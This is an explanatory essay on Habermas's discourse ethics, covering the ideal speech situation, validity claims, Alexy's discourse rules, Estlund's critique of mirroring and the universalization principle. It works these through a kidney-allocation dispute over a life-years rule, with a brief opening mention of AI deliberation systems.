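# Discourse ethics, the ideal speech situation and AI deliberation

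## Norms, reasons and discourse: the background

Discourse ethics is a theory of morality that the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed in the 1970s and 1980s. It concerns what makes norms, or rules about how people ought to treat one another, valid. A dispute over donor kidneys illustrates the problem. Suppose there are too few kidneys for the patients who need one, and a transplant authority gives each kidney to the patient who can expect to gain the most years of life from it. Older patients object because they will rarely come first. The authority points to the years of life saved. The older patients answer that they have waited longer, and that ten more years are worth as much to them as to anyone. To settle the dispute, someone has to explain what would make the rule right.

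According to discourse ethics, the rule is right only if everyone it affects, including the patients who would die waiting, could accept it in a free and equal exchange of reasons. This standard is called rational consensus, an agreement that all reach for reasons each finds convincing. A majority vote, an expert's formula or the silence of people who have given up arguing is not enough.

Engineers now build AI systems that help groups discuss and look for agreement, and one of these, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher. Such systems run on language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next and can therefore draft, summarise and reply in ordinary language. Idealized agreement also appears in proposals for alignment, the task of making an AI system follow the intentions, values or norms it is supposed to serve. Whether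 discourse ethics can guide this kind of AI deliberation, or only describe it in flattering terms, depends on what the theory demands and whether that demand is sound.

### The kidney dispute

The example has a real model. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which makes organ-sharing policy in the United States, ordered a review of its kidney rules in 2003. It held public hearings, and in 2007 a forum in Dallas on a new measure called "life years from transplant", as a timeline from OPTN records. Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years*, define the measure as a predicted difference:

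life years from transplant = expected lifespan with a transplant − expected lifespan without one

In an invented example, a woman of 35 can expect 12 more years on dialysis and 27 with a new kidney, so she gains 15. A man of 60 can expect 5 years on dialysis and 13 with the kidney, so he gains 8. She comes first under a rule that counts years gained. A rule that counted proportions would put him first, because the kidney would multiply his remaining life by 2.6 and hers by only 2.25. The authority cannot decide by arithmetic alone whether to count years or proportions.

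Age affects the formula's results through the survival estimates, although it is not a separate criterion. The Sun Journal (2007) reported that the system would favour younger patients over those in their 50s and above, and worsen the chances of older people with Type 2 diabetes. Lainie Friedman Ross, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Chicago, told Newsday that many people in their 50s and 60s could live another 20 years or more with a working kidney. "It's age discrimination," she said of the changes then under discussion.

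The committee never proposed to rank patients by life years alone. Its concept paper, OPTN (2008), combined life years with other components in a single score, including the time a patient had already spent on dialysis. The paper describes life years as "primarily a measure of utility" and dialysis time as the element of justice. The committee also considered "age matching", under which the donor could be no more than 15 years older than the recipient. Many experts thought this fairer than ignoring age, according to KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*, but the committee dropped it after the Department of Justice warned that it might be illegal age discrimination. The use of life years had faced the same charge. The system that emerged, as Eidelson (2013) described it in the *Yale Law Journal*, would no longer simply give priority to whoever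 had waited longest. Age remains an issue. HCPLive (2026), a medical news site, reports that candidates aged 65 and over receive transplants at markedly lower rates than younger ones.

The pure life-years rule is cruder than anything the committee proposed. It is also easier to argue about, because it is immediately clear who gains and who loses.

### Communicative and strategic action

Habermas's moral theory grew out of his theory of how people coordinate their actions, which he published in 1981 as *The Theory of Communicative Action*. Communicative action is speech aimed at reaching an understanding that the hearer is free to reject. Strategic action is speech or conduct aimed at getting a result from others, whether or not they are convinced.

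The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* illustrates the difference between communicative and strategic action with a snowed-in road. Neighbours may talk, find that they all want the road clear and agree to take turns clearing it. A wealthy recluse may instead ring the mayor and hint that he could withhold a campaign donation. The goal is the same in both cases, but people pursue it differently. The recluse's aim is fixed before he calls, whereas the neighbours might learn from one another that they want something else. In the kidney dispute, a patients' association acts communicatively when it gives the committee its reasons and is prepared to hear a good reply, and strategically when it threatens bad publicity.

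Habermas tended to describe strategic action as selfish, which many of his critics think was a mistake. An association that threatens bad publicity may do so entirely for the sake of other people. His distinction between strategic and communicative action does not need the assumption of selfishness, because it depends on whether the speaker wants to convince the hearer or only to make the hearer comply.

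He also claimed, more boldly, that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones. A lie, for instance, works only if the hearer takes it for an honest statement. If this holds generally, the basic function of speech is to reach understanding, and manipulation derives from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, most commentators think that he failed to prove this, partly because he defined his terms in a way that assumes the conclusion. Some, like Joseph Heath, believe that a better argument for it exists, while others believe that communicative uses depend on strategic ones. The distinction between the two uses is helpful even if Habermas was wrong about this, but his larger ambition, to find moral commitments in the act of speaking, depends more on his being right.

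### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a surgeon tells a 60-year-old man, "This kidney ought to go to the younger patient, because she will gain more years from it." In Habermas's analysis, the surgeon has made three validity claims, meaning that she implicitly vouches for three things and must justify each if he asks.

The surgeon vouches for the truth of her statement that the younger patient will gain more years. Her listener may doubt this prediction, as a dialysis patient writing for Healio (2016) did when he complained that the survival score then in use left out proper criteria of a person's state of health. She also vouches for the rightness of the norm she invokes, that kidneys should go where they add the most years. He can accept every number and still call that norm unjust, as Ross did in substance. Finally, she vouches for her own sincerity. If her real reason is that her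 clinic's published results look better when its patients are young, she has misled him even if her estimate is accurate and the norm is a good one.

Habermas argued that a hearer can reject any utterance from these three standpoints and no others. But the philosopher Andreas Dorschel pointed out that one can also object to a remark because it was too loud or in poor style, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the number three is better read as an assumption of the theory than as a result. The exact number matters little in practice. The list is useful for identifying what a disagreement is about, because evidence about survival rates will not persuade a man who thinks the norm is unfair, and defending the norm will not persuade him if he believes the surgeon is lying.

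A more serious objection is that people can understand each other without agreeing. Habermas held that to understand an utterance is to know what would make it acceptable, and he often wrote as if reaching understanding and reaching agreement were the same thing. But the man of 60 understands the surgeon perfectly and still does not accept her reason as a reason for giving up the kidney. Heath concludes that only the claim to truth is bound up with the meaning of what people say, so claims to rightness would need some other backing. Habermas later separated a weak form of communicative action, in which the parties exchange reasons and information about the world, from a strong form, in which they come to share the norms that bind them. He thereby conceded that understanding and agreement differ, but he did not show how the parties get from the weak form to the strong.

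### When talk becomes discourse

Most conversations never reach this point because people rely on shared assumptions about facts and norms, and clear up small misunderstandings as they go. The surgeon can correct a patient who thinks the score measures how ill he is, but further explanation won't settle the disagreement if he understands the score and rejects the rule behind it.

If people who dispute a claim want to go on without threats or tricks, they are left with discourse in Habermas's special sense, an exchange of reasons that tests the claim and in which only argument is meant to decide. He called this the "unforced force of the better argument", and among his conditions for it is that nobody affected may be shut out. This sense of "discourse" is much narrower than the ordinary English one, and it excludes sales pitches and negotiations in which each side trades concessions.

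Not every decision should be a discourse. A transplant coordinator with a kidney on ice and a ranked list of candidates cannot debate with each candidate whether the ranking is fair. Habermas accepted that modern societies need offices and markets in which people may act without justifying everything anew. At a benefits office, for example, a claimant either qualifies or does not. But Habermas held that the purpose and limits of such institutions must be open to argument among the people who live under them. For kidney allocation, this means people should debate the rule when they choose it, well before anyone applies it.

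People justify a rule with typical cases in mind, but they will also have to apply it to untypical ones, such as a patient of 63 whose illness is so rare that the survival model has hardly any data on it. Following the legal theorist Klaus Günther, Habermas assigned such cases to separate discourses of application, in which participants ask which of several valid norms fits the full description of the situation. What they learn may lead them to revise the rule.

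### Pragmatic, ethical and moral questions

"What should we do about the kidneys?" can be three different questions, and Habermas thought that each calls for its own kind of argument.

Taken pragmatically, the question is which means best serve a goal that nobody disputes. If the goal is to add as many years of life as possible, for example, the task is to find the formula that predicts those years most accurately. Stedman and colleagues address this task when they propose better estimates for older candidates. The resulting "ought" holds only for those who share the goal.

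Habermas used "ethical" more narrowly than most English speakers do, for questions about who we are and what life is good for us. An 80-year-old woman may ask whether a transplant belongs in the life she wants to lead. Citizens may ask whether they see their country as a place where the young come first or one where people wait their turn. Good answers draw on a particular history and set of values, so they may not suit other people or countries.

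A moral question is about what everyone can accept, whatever their idea of a good life. Its answers bind without exception, and a norm either passes or fails, whereas values come in degrees. If the life-years rule wrongs older patients, it wrongs them in a society devoted to youth as much as in one that reveres age. Moral answers also limit the answers to other kinds of question, so no nation may defend an injustice by saying that it expresses the national character.

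The same issue can be treated in more than one of these ways, and the committee's score shows how easily they are confused. Specialists can improve the estimate of life years and count days on dialysis exactly, but whoever decides how much one should weigh against the other is answering an ethical or moral question, not a technical one, perhaps without noticing. People can also disagree about whether a question is ethical or moral. An older patient may hear "we are a country that puts the young first" as the very injustice he is complaining about.

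### From Kant to *Between Facts and Norms*

Discourse ethics descends from Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells a person to act only on principles that she could will as a universal law. A person can apply this test alone. The surgeon asks herself whether she could want every hospital to follow the life-years rule, but she relies on her own picture of what old age and dialysis are like. Discourse ethics keeps Kant's demand that a norm hold for everyone, but has the people concerned carry out the test. Habermas (1998) wrote that agreement depends on the "nonsubstitutable 'yes' or 'no' responses of each individual" and also on each of them getting beyond a self-centred view. The man of 60 must therefore speak for himself, but "I want the kidney" is not a sufficient argument. *Discourse Ethics*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, names Aristotle as a second ancestor because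 of his attention to the life people share in a community.

In a 1973 paper, Apel tried to give a minimal ethics an "ultimate" justification by showing that anyone who communicates at all has already accepted certain norms. Habermas adopted much of this argument in the essays of *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), but he came to think that Apel claimed too much. In his view, no substantive moral norm follows directly from the rules of argument. So in the kidney case, the philosopher has no allocation rule to offer, but can describe how patients, doctors and everyone else affected would have to go about finding one. Habermas's principles (D) and (U) state the standard that the rule would have to meet.

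From 1991 Habermas drew the line between ethical and moral questions described above, and remarked that by his own definitions the theory should have been called a discourse theory of morality. He also turned to law. In a society whose members hold very different beliefs, few norms can win everyone's agreement, and those few are not enough to run a health service. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) he argued that law can fill the gap if it is made in the right way. Statutes are legitimate only if all citizens can assent to them in a lawmaking process that is itself legally organised. Law must remain compatible with morality, though legislators do not deduce it from morality. It also depends on exchange between formal bodies and unregulated public discussion. The American kidney dispute involved some of both, with hearings and a request for information as well as angry patients in the newspapers.

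Habermas died in Starnberg, Bavaria, on 14 March 2026, aged 96. He set out discourse ethics in a series of essays rather than a single definitive book. Over the course of these essays he changed the wording of his two principles and reversed the order in which he derived them, so an objection to the 1983 version may not apply to the 1996 version.

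## The ideal speech situation: its rules and its status

An agreement about the kidney rule proves little if the transplant centres wrote the agenda or the patients were afraid of their doctors. Habermas needed a way to tell a rational consensus from a deceptive one. He described the conditions a discussion would have to meet for its consensus to count as rational, because asking people whether their agreement was rational would only produce another agreement that needed checking. An ideal speech situation is a discussion that is open to all, gives everyone equal chances to speak and question, and is free of coercion and deception. Habermas introduced the idea in the early 1970s and developed it in a 1973 essay on theories of truth, "Wahrheitstheorien".

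### Equal chances to speak

Outside events can disturb a discussion, but so can its own structure, for instance when one party alone decides what is on the agenda. Habermas argued that the structure is free of constraint when everyone has the same chances to perform speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising or ordering. His essay sets four symmetry conditions:

- All potential participants have an equal chance to open a discussion and to keep it going with questions and answers, objections and replies.
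- All have an equal chance to offer interpretations, assertions, explanations and justifications, and to challenge those of others, so that no preconception escapes criticism for good.
- All have an equal chance to express their attitudes, feelings and wishes, so that they are open with one another and with themselves.
- All have an equal chance to give orders and refuse them, to permit and forbid, and to make and accept promises, so that obligations never run in one direction only.

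The University of Groningen lecture slide *Habermas' consensus theory of truth* illustrates the idea with equal chances to take part and to give justifications. A well-run meeting can come close to providing those, but the conditions on expressing feelings and giving orders are harder to meet because they also apply to how people deal with each other outside the meeting. Suppose a dialysis patient and her kidney specialist each get five minutes at a public hearing. She still cannot speak as freely as he can if he will decide next week whether to refer her for a transplant.

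The requirement that every preconception be open to criticism also applies to the language people argue in. Habermas thought that the force of an argument depends partly on how people describe the problem, because the description determines what counts as evidence. If a committee defines benefit as years of life gained, survival curves count as evidence but a patient's exhaustion after eight years on dialysis does not. Participants must be able to stop and question that definition.

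Habermas made all four conditions formal because a list of good reasons would itself have been placed beyond criticism. The drawback is that the conditions rule out distortions without explaining what makes one argument better than another. A consensus is therefore fully secure only if people could have gone on talking until nobody had an objection left, which no committee has time to do.

### Alexy's rules

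In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, Habermas used a catalogue of rules by the legal theorist Robert Alexy, who had based it partly on Habermas's own earlier conditions. Habermas sorted the rules into three levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these levels correspond to viewing an argument as a product, as a procedure and as a process.

At the logical level, an argument is a set of reasons supporting a conclusion. Speakers may not contradict themselves, and different speakers may not use the same expression with different meanings. A speaker who applies a term to one case must also be ready to apply it to every case that is alike in the relevant respects. A doctor who calls it unfair to pass over a young patient after six years of waiting must say the same of an old patient who has waited as long, unless she can name a relevant difference. Habermas saw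 no ethical content in these rules, and a committee could follow all of them while excluding outsiders from its discussions.

The dialectical level concerns the contest between arguments. Speakers may assert only what they really believe, and anyone who disputes a statement or norm that is not under discussion must give a reason for bringing it up. For example, someone who interrupts the kidney debate to demand a debate on private property must explain why. Habermas did find some ethical content in these rules, since people who follow them treat one another as partners in a common inquiry.

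"Rhetorical" is a confusing name for the remaining level, which has nothing to do with fine speaking. It covers what the process of communication would have to be like for people to trust that arguments alone had decided the matter. The rules are these:

- Access: everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
- Questioning: everyone may question any assertion.
- Introducing claims: everyone may introduce any assertion.
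- Expression: everyone may express attitudes, wishes and needs.
- Freedom from coercion: no coercion, internal or external, may prevent a speaker from using these rights.

The right of expression matters because moral arguments draw on what people need. The older patient's account of his days on dialysis therefore contributes to the argument even before he has drawn any conclusion from it. The access rule does not provide for people who cannot yet argue, such as a two-year-old who needs a kidney, so somebody would have to speak for him. Habermas then used the rhetorical rules as premises in his argument for principle (U).

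From the 1990s Habermas usually gave a shorter list of four presuppositions: nobody who could make a relevant contribution is left out, all have an equal voice, all say what they mean without deceiving others or themselves, and no coercion affects the process or the result. This list is easier to remember, but it defines access a little more narrowly than Alexy's. Someone has to judge which contributions are relevant, so a chairman could exclude a patient he finds tiresome by claiming that she has nothing relevant to add.

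### What speakers presuppose

Habermas claimed that anyone who argues in earnest already takes these rules to hold. He did not offer them as advice for running meetings. If the head of the transplant authority announced, "We convinced everyone concerned that the rule is fair, once we had kept the dialysis patients out of the room," her hearers would object that she had convinced only the people who were left. Habermas used odd sentences like this to reveal the presuppositions. He also tried to show that critics who argue against a presupposition rely on it as they do so, which he called a performative contradiction. This test is fallible, and if nobody can find such a contradiction, the list of presuppositions has to change.

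In the 1973 essay, Habermas wrote that the ideal speech situation is an assumption that people in a discourse unavoidably make about one another, not an empirical phenomenon or a mere construct. Real discussions rarely achieve full inclusion and equality, so the assumption is usually at least partly false, and the ideal is not a prediction of how discussions will go. Nobody can ever certify that a discussion has met the ideal.

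Habermas was interested in how false assumptions can have real effects. In the interview *Kommunikative Vernunft* (Krüger, Demmerling and Habermas, 2016), he gave the example of elections. People would not vote unless they assumed that every vote counts, and when experience keeps contradicting this assumption, more of them stay at home or turn to populists. Similarly, patients testify at a public hearing because they assume that the committee might change its mind. If they learn that it voted the week before, they will probably stop coming or start shouting, and their anger is evidence that they had been making that assumption.

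A speaker who violates a presupposition of this sort, for example by ignoring a good objection, is still arguing, only badly. Such presuppositions therefore differ from the rules of chess, since someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess. They also differ from a debating club's time limits, which an outsider with a watch can check, because only participants who follow the arguments can judge whether they tested a claim hard enough.

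Perhaps not everyone who argues makes these assumptions. A lobbyist at the hearing may expect no fairness and argue only because it sometimes works. Habermas would answer that such strategic arguing depends on earnest argument, as a lie depends on honest speech. This is plausible for lobbyists. But if Habermas counts people as "arguing in earnest" only when they make the presuppositions, his claim is true by definition, and we cannot learn from it how many people actually argue that way. This problem resembles the circularity that commentators found in his account of strategic speech.

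### Why Habermas came to regret the term

In 1973 Habermas used the ideal speech situation for two purposes, and both led to problems. The first was to distinguish genuine from deceptive consensus. The second was to explain what truth is, by defining a true statement as one on which everyone would agree in an ideal speech situation.

The ideal speech situation is hard to use as a criterion because, as Habermas admitted in the same essay, people can never establish beyond doubt whether its conditions hold, and they often notice a constraint only in retrospect. For example, the patients at a hearing may realise years later that none of them dared to mention money. Partly to address this difficulty, he called the ideal a presupposition, which people rely on even though they cannot verify it.

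Habermas's definition of truth as ideal agreement was harder to defend. Whether a transplanted kidney will last fifteen years depends on the kidney and the recipient, and agreement cannot change it. He soon saw the problems and never allowed "Wahrheitstheorien" to appear in English. He later stopped defining truth by ideal agreement but continued to define moral rightness that way. The definition is easier to defend for rightness, because no physical outcome, such as a kidney failing, could prove a unanimous moral judgement wrong, although anyone who believes in moral facts independent of us will still object.

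In his early texts, Habermas called the ideal an anticipation of a future form of life in which people would deal with each other purely through communicative action. This sounded like a plan for a society, and readers mistook it for one. In the interview with Krüger and colleagues, he regretted choosing the expression "ideal speech situation", which he called quite misleading because it is reifying, meaning that it turns an assumption into a thing. He complained that people who picture a perfect debating chamber in the future forget the role the assumption plays in ordinary talk now.

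The critics had not simply misread Habermas, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he continued well into the 1990s, including in *Between Facts and Norms*, to write of an ideal condition that real discussions should approximate. The conditions themselves changed little, and the main difference is in how people are supposed to use them. On the later view, people may treat a discussion's result as reasonable as long as their scrutiny turns up no obvious exclusion, manipulation or suppressed argument, and they reopen the matter when it does. They need not measure how far the discussion fell short of the ideal.

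### The original position and the ideal observer

Other philosophers have also explained moral correctness in terms of an idealized point of view, but they idealize different things. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society in an "original position". A "veil of ignorance" hides from them their own class, talents and idea of a good life, though they know general facts about economics and psychology. Each wants to do as well as possible for herself, but the choice is fair because nobody can tailor the principles to her own case.

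The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 to analyse moral judgements through the reactions of an ideal observer. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine every experience, favours nobody, feels no distorting passion, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

| | Ideal speech situation | Original position | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | People know their own situation and may bring in any fact | Parties know general facts but not who they are | The observer knows all non-moral facts |
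| Motives | A common wish to find the right norm | Each party's own advantage | No particular interests or passions |
| Procedure | Open argument with equal rights | A choice under fixed restrictions | None beyond the observer's own reaction |
| Persons | The people affected, with ordinary abilities | Imagined rational choosers | One imagined, perfected person |

Rawls meant the veil of ignorance for a society's basic institutions, so applying it to kidney allocation stretches it somewhat. Behind the veil, a chooser would not know whether she was 35 or 60 and would have to weigh the risk of being either. Firth's ideal observer would feel the hopes of both patients and react. In a discourse, the 60-year-old patient knows his age, explains what the rule would do to him, and waits for an answer.

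In a 1995 exchange with Rawls, Habermas objected that the veil of ignorance removes differences between people that they ought to work through together. But Rawls had a good reason to remove them in the original position, since people who know their own place in society tend to argue for what benefits them. Habermas lets people keep this knowledge, so in the ideal speech situation only their willingness to give way to a better argument can keep self-interest in check. He therefore has to assume much better motives than Rawls does.

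### When one condition fails

A discussion may come closer to the ideal without getting better, for a reason the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. When several conditions together would produce the best result but one of them cannot be met, it may be better to depart from some of the others as well. Economists call this the problem of the second best.

In an invented example, the transplant authority holds its hearing at an hour when most older patients are on dialysis. Ten people speak, nine for the life-years rule and one against it. The chair gives each speaker five minutes, so the committee hears 45 minutes for the rule and five against. Giving the lone opponent 25 minutes would have treated the speakers less equally, but the committee would have had a better chance of hearing what the absent patients had to say. Equal time is a sound rule when everyone is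 present, but when most of one side is missing, it lets their exclusion bias the result.

Honesty can also mislead. If the nine exaggerate the rule's benefits and the patient admits every weakness in his case, the committee will think his case weaker than it is.

Dividing speaking time more fairly often does make a discussion fairer, and none of this proves that partial improvements usually do harm. But a reviewer cannot assume that a partial improvement helps without examining how the conditions work together in the particular case. Showing that the hearing met three of Habermas's four presuppositions therefore does not show that it was better than a hearing that met two.

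### Estlund's case against mirroring

The American political philosopher David Estlund has built a theory of political conduct on this problem. He set it out in the essay *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (Estlund 2006) and returned to the subject in a chapter of *Democratic Authority*. He argues against the "mirroring doctrine", the view that real discussion should resemble ideal discussion as far as possible. He cites Joshua Cohen, a theorist of deliberative democracy, who wrote in 1989 that institutions should mirror the ideal procedure.

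Estlund values ideal deliberation because it would tend to produce good decisions. It brings in many perspectives, and power does not skew the result. But he argues that people would lose too much if they followed its rules in all public communication. He describes two characters whose work few of us would want to end. Kurt has unequal access because he can afford to publish his own and his friends' poetry, and most poets cannot. Francis makes films that change the outlook of millions without containing a single argument.

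In political argument, by contrast, Estlund thinks it would be desirable if everybody kept to the ideal rules, though he is cautious about the blurred edges of politics. But when most speakers have stopped observing those rules, he thinks a looser standard applies, which he calls "wide civility". He compares the duty not to interrupt with the duty to drive on the right, which lapses where most people drive on the left. Under wide civility, the side that power has put at a disadvantage may use some power of its own to bring the result closer to the one an ideal discussion would have reached.

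His own example is a debate on farm subsidies in which representatives support the subsidies to get campaign money from the farm lobby. Opponents may answer with loudspeakers playing the sounds of cash registers and mooing cattle. Suppose something similar happens at the kidney hearing. The transplant centres have also paid for a large advertising campaign, and their spokesman is giving interviews on the steps outside. A group of older patients drowns him out for ten minutes with recordings of people who were on dialysis during the hearing. They are interrupting him and using noise where the ideal permits only argument, so the discussion now breaks more rules than before. But reporters hear an objection that the timetable and the advertising had kept from them, and the committee comes under pressure to consider it. Each side's case now has a better chance of getting the weight it deserves.

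The protest does not restore the ideal. Estlund remarks that if two people hold guns to each other's heads, neither can dictate terms as easily as before, but they are hardly in an ideal speech situation. He allows the looser standard only for the side that is not getting a proper hearing, and protesters may not suppress the other side's message until it disappears. He also would not allow the loudspeakers inside the committee room. He accepts mirroring for formal bodies such as legislatures, where it is clear who is bound by the rules, the public can watch the members, and anyone who finds the rules too restrictive can protest outside.

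Estlund thinks Habermas's view is closer to his own than to Cohen's, because Habermas wanted public discussion outside formal bodies to stay "anarchic", even though money and prejudice could influence it more freely.

Deciding when a discussion is skewed, and by how much, is difficult. The transplant centres may believe that newspapers always side with grieving families, and bring their own loudspeakers. Estlund answers the worry about escalation by comparing his protesters with people who practise civil disobedience, who run the same risk and have to use their judgement. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the risk defeats his argument, but it does not settle which side is disadvantaged. People can check for some kinds of skew without knowing the right allocation rule, for example by comparing the time of the hearing with the opening hours of the dialysis clinics. But to know whether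 their protest has corrected the skew or created a new one, the patients would need some idea of what an undistorted discussion would conclude, and Habermas insists that nobody can work this out alone.

### A standard for criticism

People can use the ideal to criticize real discussions even if it is not a blueprint for them. Estlund calls it a template to lay over real discussions to spot deviations. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), a later overview of his book, he again starts from the ideal and then looks for ways to offset the damage where real discussion departs from it. Habermas described the critic's work in similar terms in the 2016 interview. The critic can compare a practice with the assumptions that people make when they take part in it, so she need not bring in a standard of her own. For example, an authority that invites patients to testify implies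 that their testimony can make a difference. If it schedules the hearing so that they cannot come, the critic can object that it has not honored its own invitation.

Used in this way, the ideal can discredit a result but never prove one right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discovering a violation casts doubt on the outcome. When no one has found a violation, one may still have gone unnoticed.

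The second-best problem matters less when the ideal is used for criticism. Someone designing an institution wants to infer that a hearing closer to the ideal will give better results, which is an unreliable inference. A critic needs to infer only that, because the older patients were missing, the committee's agreement is not yet a good reason to think the rule is right. This holds even if nobody knows how to fix the hearing.

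Every real discussion breaks some condition, however, so the losing side can always find a reason to reject the result. Habermas requires only that people meet the conditions sufficiently, but doesn't specify how much is sufficient. A reasonable critic would also have to show that the fault could have changed the result, for example because the absent patients had an objection that nobody else raised.

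Criticism cannot be entirely separated from design. Someone who objects to the time of a hearing is suggesting that it be held at another time, and Habermas wrote in 1983 that institutions must take precautions so that discussions can come close enough to what participants presuppose. But a small improvement does not require a plan for the perfect hearing. The authority can move the next session to a time when the patients are free, then see whether they say anything the committee had not already heard.

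## The universalization principle and the argument for it

Showing that older patients were missing from the hearing casts doubt on the committee's agreement, but it does not show which kidney rule would be right. Habermas proposed two principles that a valid norm must satisfy. The discourse principle, (D), ties a norm's validity to the approval of the people it affects. The universalization principle, (U), specifies what those people must be able to accept if the norm is a moral one. He also tried to prove that anyone who argues about norms is already committed to (U), even someone who thinks nobody can justify a moral claim. Few philosophers believe the proof succeeds, though some of its critics would keep one or both principles.

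### Two principles in two versions

In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, the principles come to this:

- (D): A norm can claim validity only if it meets, or could meet, with the approval of everyone affected, as participants in a practical discourse.
- (U): A norm is valid only if all affected can accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance will probably have for the satisfaction of everyone's interests, and prefer these to the consequences of the known alternatives.

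A practical discourse is a discourse about what people should do. The later version comes from *The Inclusion of the Other*, part of which Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, makes available separately:

- (D): Only norms that could win the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse can claim validity.
- (U): A norm is valid if and only if all concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for each individual's interests and value-orientations.

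The published translation of the later (U) has "valid when", which the Stanford Encyclopedia corrects to "if and only if". The 1983 principle states a condition that every valid norm must meet, but a norm that meets it might still be invalid. Under the later principle, any norm that passes the test is valid. Habermas also dropped the comparison with alternatives, which makes the test easier to pass, and took account of people's values as well as their interests.

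(D) is mainly useful for exposing invalid norms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a test, in which agreement reached in the right way is good evidence that a norm is valid but does not make it valid. Habermas went further and wrote that agreement helps to make a moral norm valid, so patients and doctors who agree on a kidney rule under the right conditions are partly its authors.

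### The clauses of (U)

The phrase "foreseeable consequences and side effects" means that participants in a discourse have to examine how a norm would affect people, whereas Kant's test concerned the form of a principle. One side effect of the life-years rule might be that older patients, with little hope of a kidney from the list, ask their adult children for one. People can weigh only the effects they foresee, so a verdict under (U) may turn out to be wrong when unforeseen effects appear.

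"General observance" means that they consider what would happen if everyone followed the norm. A surgeon who gives one kidney to her neighbour out of turn may do little harm, but if all surgeons did the same, patients without friends in medicine would always come last. However, (U) as worded leaves out the harm that results when people break a norm. If some clinics would exaggerate their patients' life expectancy to win kidneys under a life-years rule, the damage would come from breaking the rule, so (U) would exclude it, although any sensible committee would consider it. Habermas later gave law part of the task of making people comply, because it is unreasonable to expect anyone to follow a norm that others ignore.

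The relevant effects are those on "each individual's interests and value-orientations". Value-orientations are people's ideas of what is worth having or doing, such as a donor family's wish that a kidney should go to someone nearby. Habermas included them so that participants in a discussion would not push aside the outlook of a particular person or group. The phrase "each individual" also rules out simply adding up gains and losses. A total of 1,500 extra years of life is a reason in favour of a rule, but it does not justify the rule to a patient who gets none of them.

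The requirement of joint acceptance is harder to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a criticism by Christopher McMahon, who distinguishes two readings. People either judge the norm independently and reach the same judgement, which is the weak reading, or form a single judgement together, which is the strong one. He thinks Habermas holds the strong view and that it is incoherent. If each participant must suspend judgement until all the others have voted, nobody has a reason to judge from her own perspective. And if a norm needs everyone's assent, a surgeon who breaks it cancels it by doing so, and nobody can say she did wrong.

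The second difficulty seems avoidable, because (U) requires that everyone *could* accept the norm, and one surgeon's refusal doesn't prove that she could not. Habermas's own explanation also suggests a less extreme requirement than McMahon's strong reading. Participants must take up one another's perspectives and be ready to revise how they describe themselves and others. Each can say yes or no for herself after a discussion that has changed her understanding of what the rule does.

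Free acceptance excludes deals as well as threats. If an older man drops his complaint because a transplant centre promises him better dialysis appointments, he may have made a reasonable bargain, but he has not accepted the rule in the sense that (U) requires.

### The life-years rule put to the test

The participants might consider the pure life-years rule using the two invented patients from the beginning: the woman of 35, who would gain 15 years, and the man of 60, who would gain 8. They would first find out who is affected and how.

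| Who is affected | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| The woman of 35 | An early transplant | A low rank if she needs another kidney at 60 |
| The man of 60 | None while younger patients keep joining the list | Perhaps his only chance of a transplant |
| Younger patients with a second serious illness | A transplant if few others gain more | A low rank because they are sicker |
| Adult children of older patients | Better prospects if they fall ill young | Pressure to give up a kidney |
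| Donors' families | Knowing that the gift added many years | No weight for other wishes they may have |
| People who are healthy now | Better prospects if they fall ill young | Worse prospects if they fall ill old |

Then they sort the objections. "I want the kidney" gives nobody else a reason to reject the rule, and neither does a transplant centre's complaint that its income would fall. But the man can also object that the rule will disadvantage him for as long as younger patients keep joining the list, and that waiting will never improve his position. The woman can recognize this as a reason because its force does not depend on being 60, and she would object in the same way to a rule that always put her last.

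She also has a reason he can share. If the kidney goes to whoever has waited longest, she may lose 15 years so that he can gain 8, and he has already lived 25 years that she may never have. He cannot dismiss this by repeating that he was there first. Each now has to look for a rule that answers the other's objection.

Suppose they propose to set aside some kidneys for the patients who have waited longest. Out of 100 kidneys a year, 80 go to patients who gain 15 years each and 20 to patients who gain 8:

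80 × 15 + 20 × 8 = 1,360 years

The revised rule produces 140 fewer years than the 1,500 the pure rule would have produced. In return, waiting now improves the man's chances, and his children are under less pressure to donate. The woman keeps most of her advantage and gains some protection for her own old age. The participants then have to test the revised rule from the beginning, since it could have side effects too, such as patients starting dialysis early to build up waiting time. The real committee's combined score, which gave credit for time on dialysis, was another way to answer the same two objections.

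### What the test leaves open

Some rules clearly fail (U). If the authority sold each kidney to the highest bidder, a poor patient would have an objection that a rich patient would share if he were in the same position. A rule that let doctors pass over patients they dislike fails for the same reason. The pure life-years rule probably fails too, because the older man has an objection that others can share and a modest change to the rule would answer it. This is less certain, because someone might still show that the change has worse effects than anyone expected.

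(U) does not establish why the authority should set aside 20 kidneys rather than 10 or 30. Setting aside 10 would lose 70 years of life a year, and setting aside 30 would lose 210. The man may reasonably want 30 and the woman 10, and (U) provides no way to weigh his chance of a transplant against her lost years. Under the 1983 wording, no number passes if each person has to prefer the rule's consequences to those of every known alternative. Under the later wording, several numbers may pass, and the authority needs some other way to choose among them, such as a vote.

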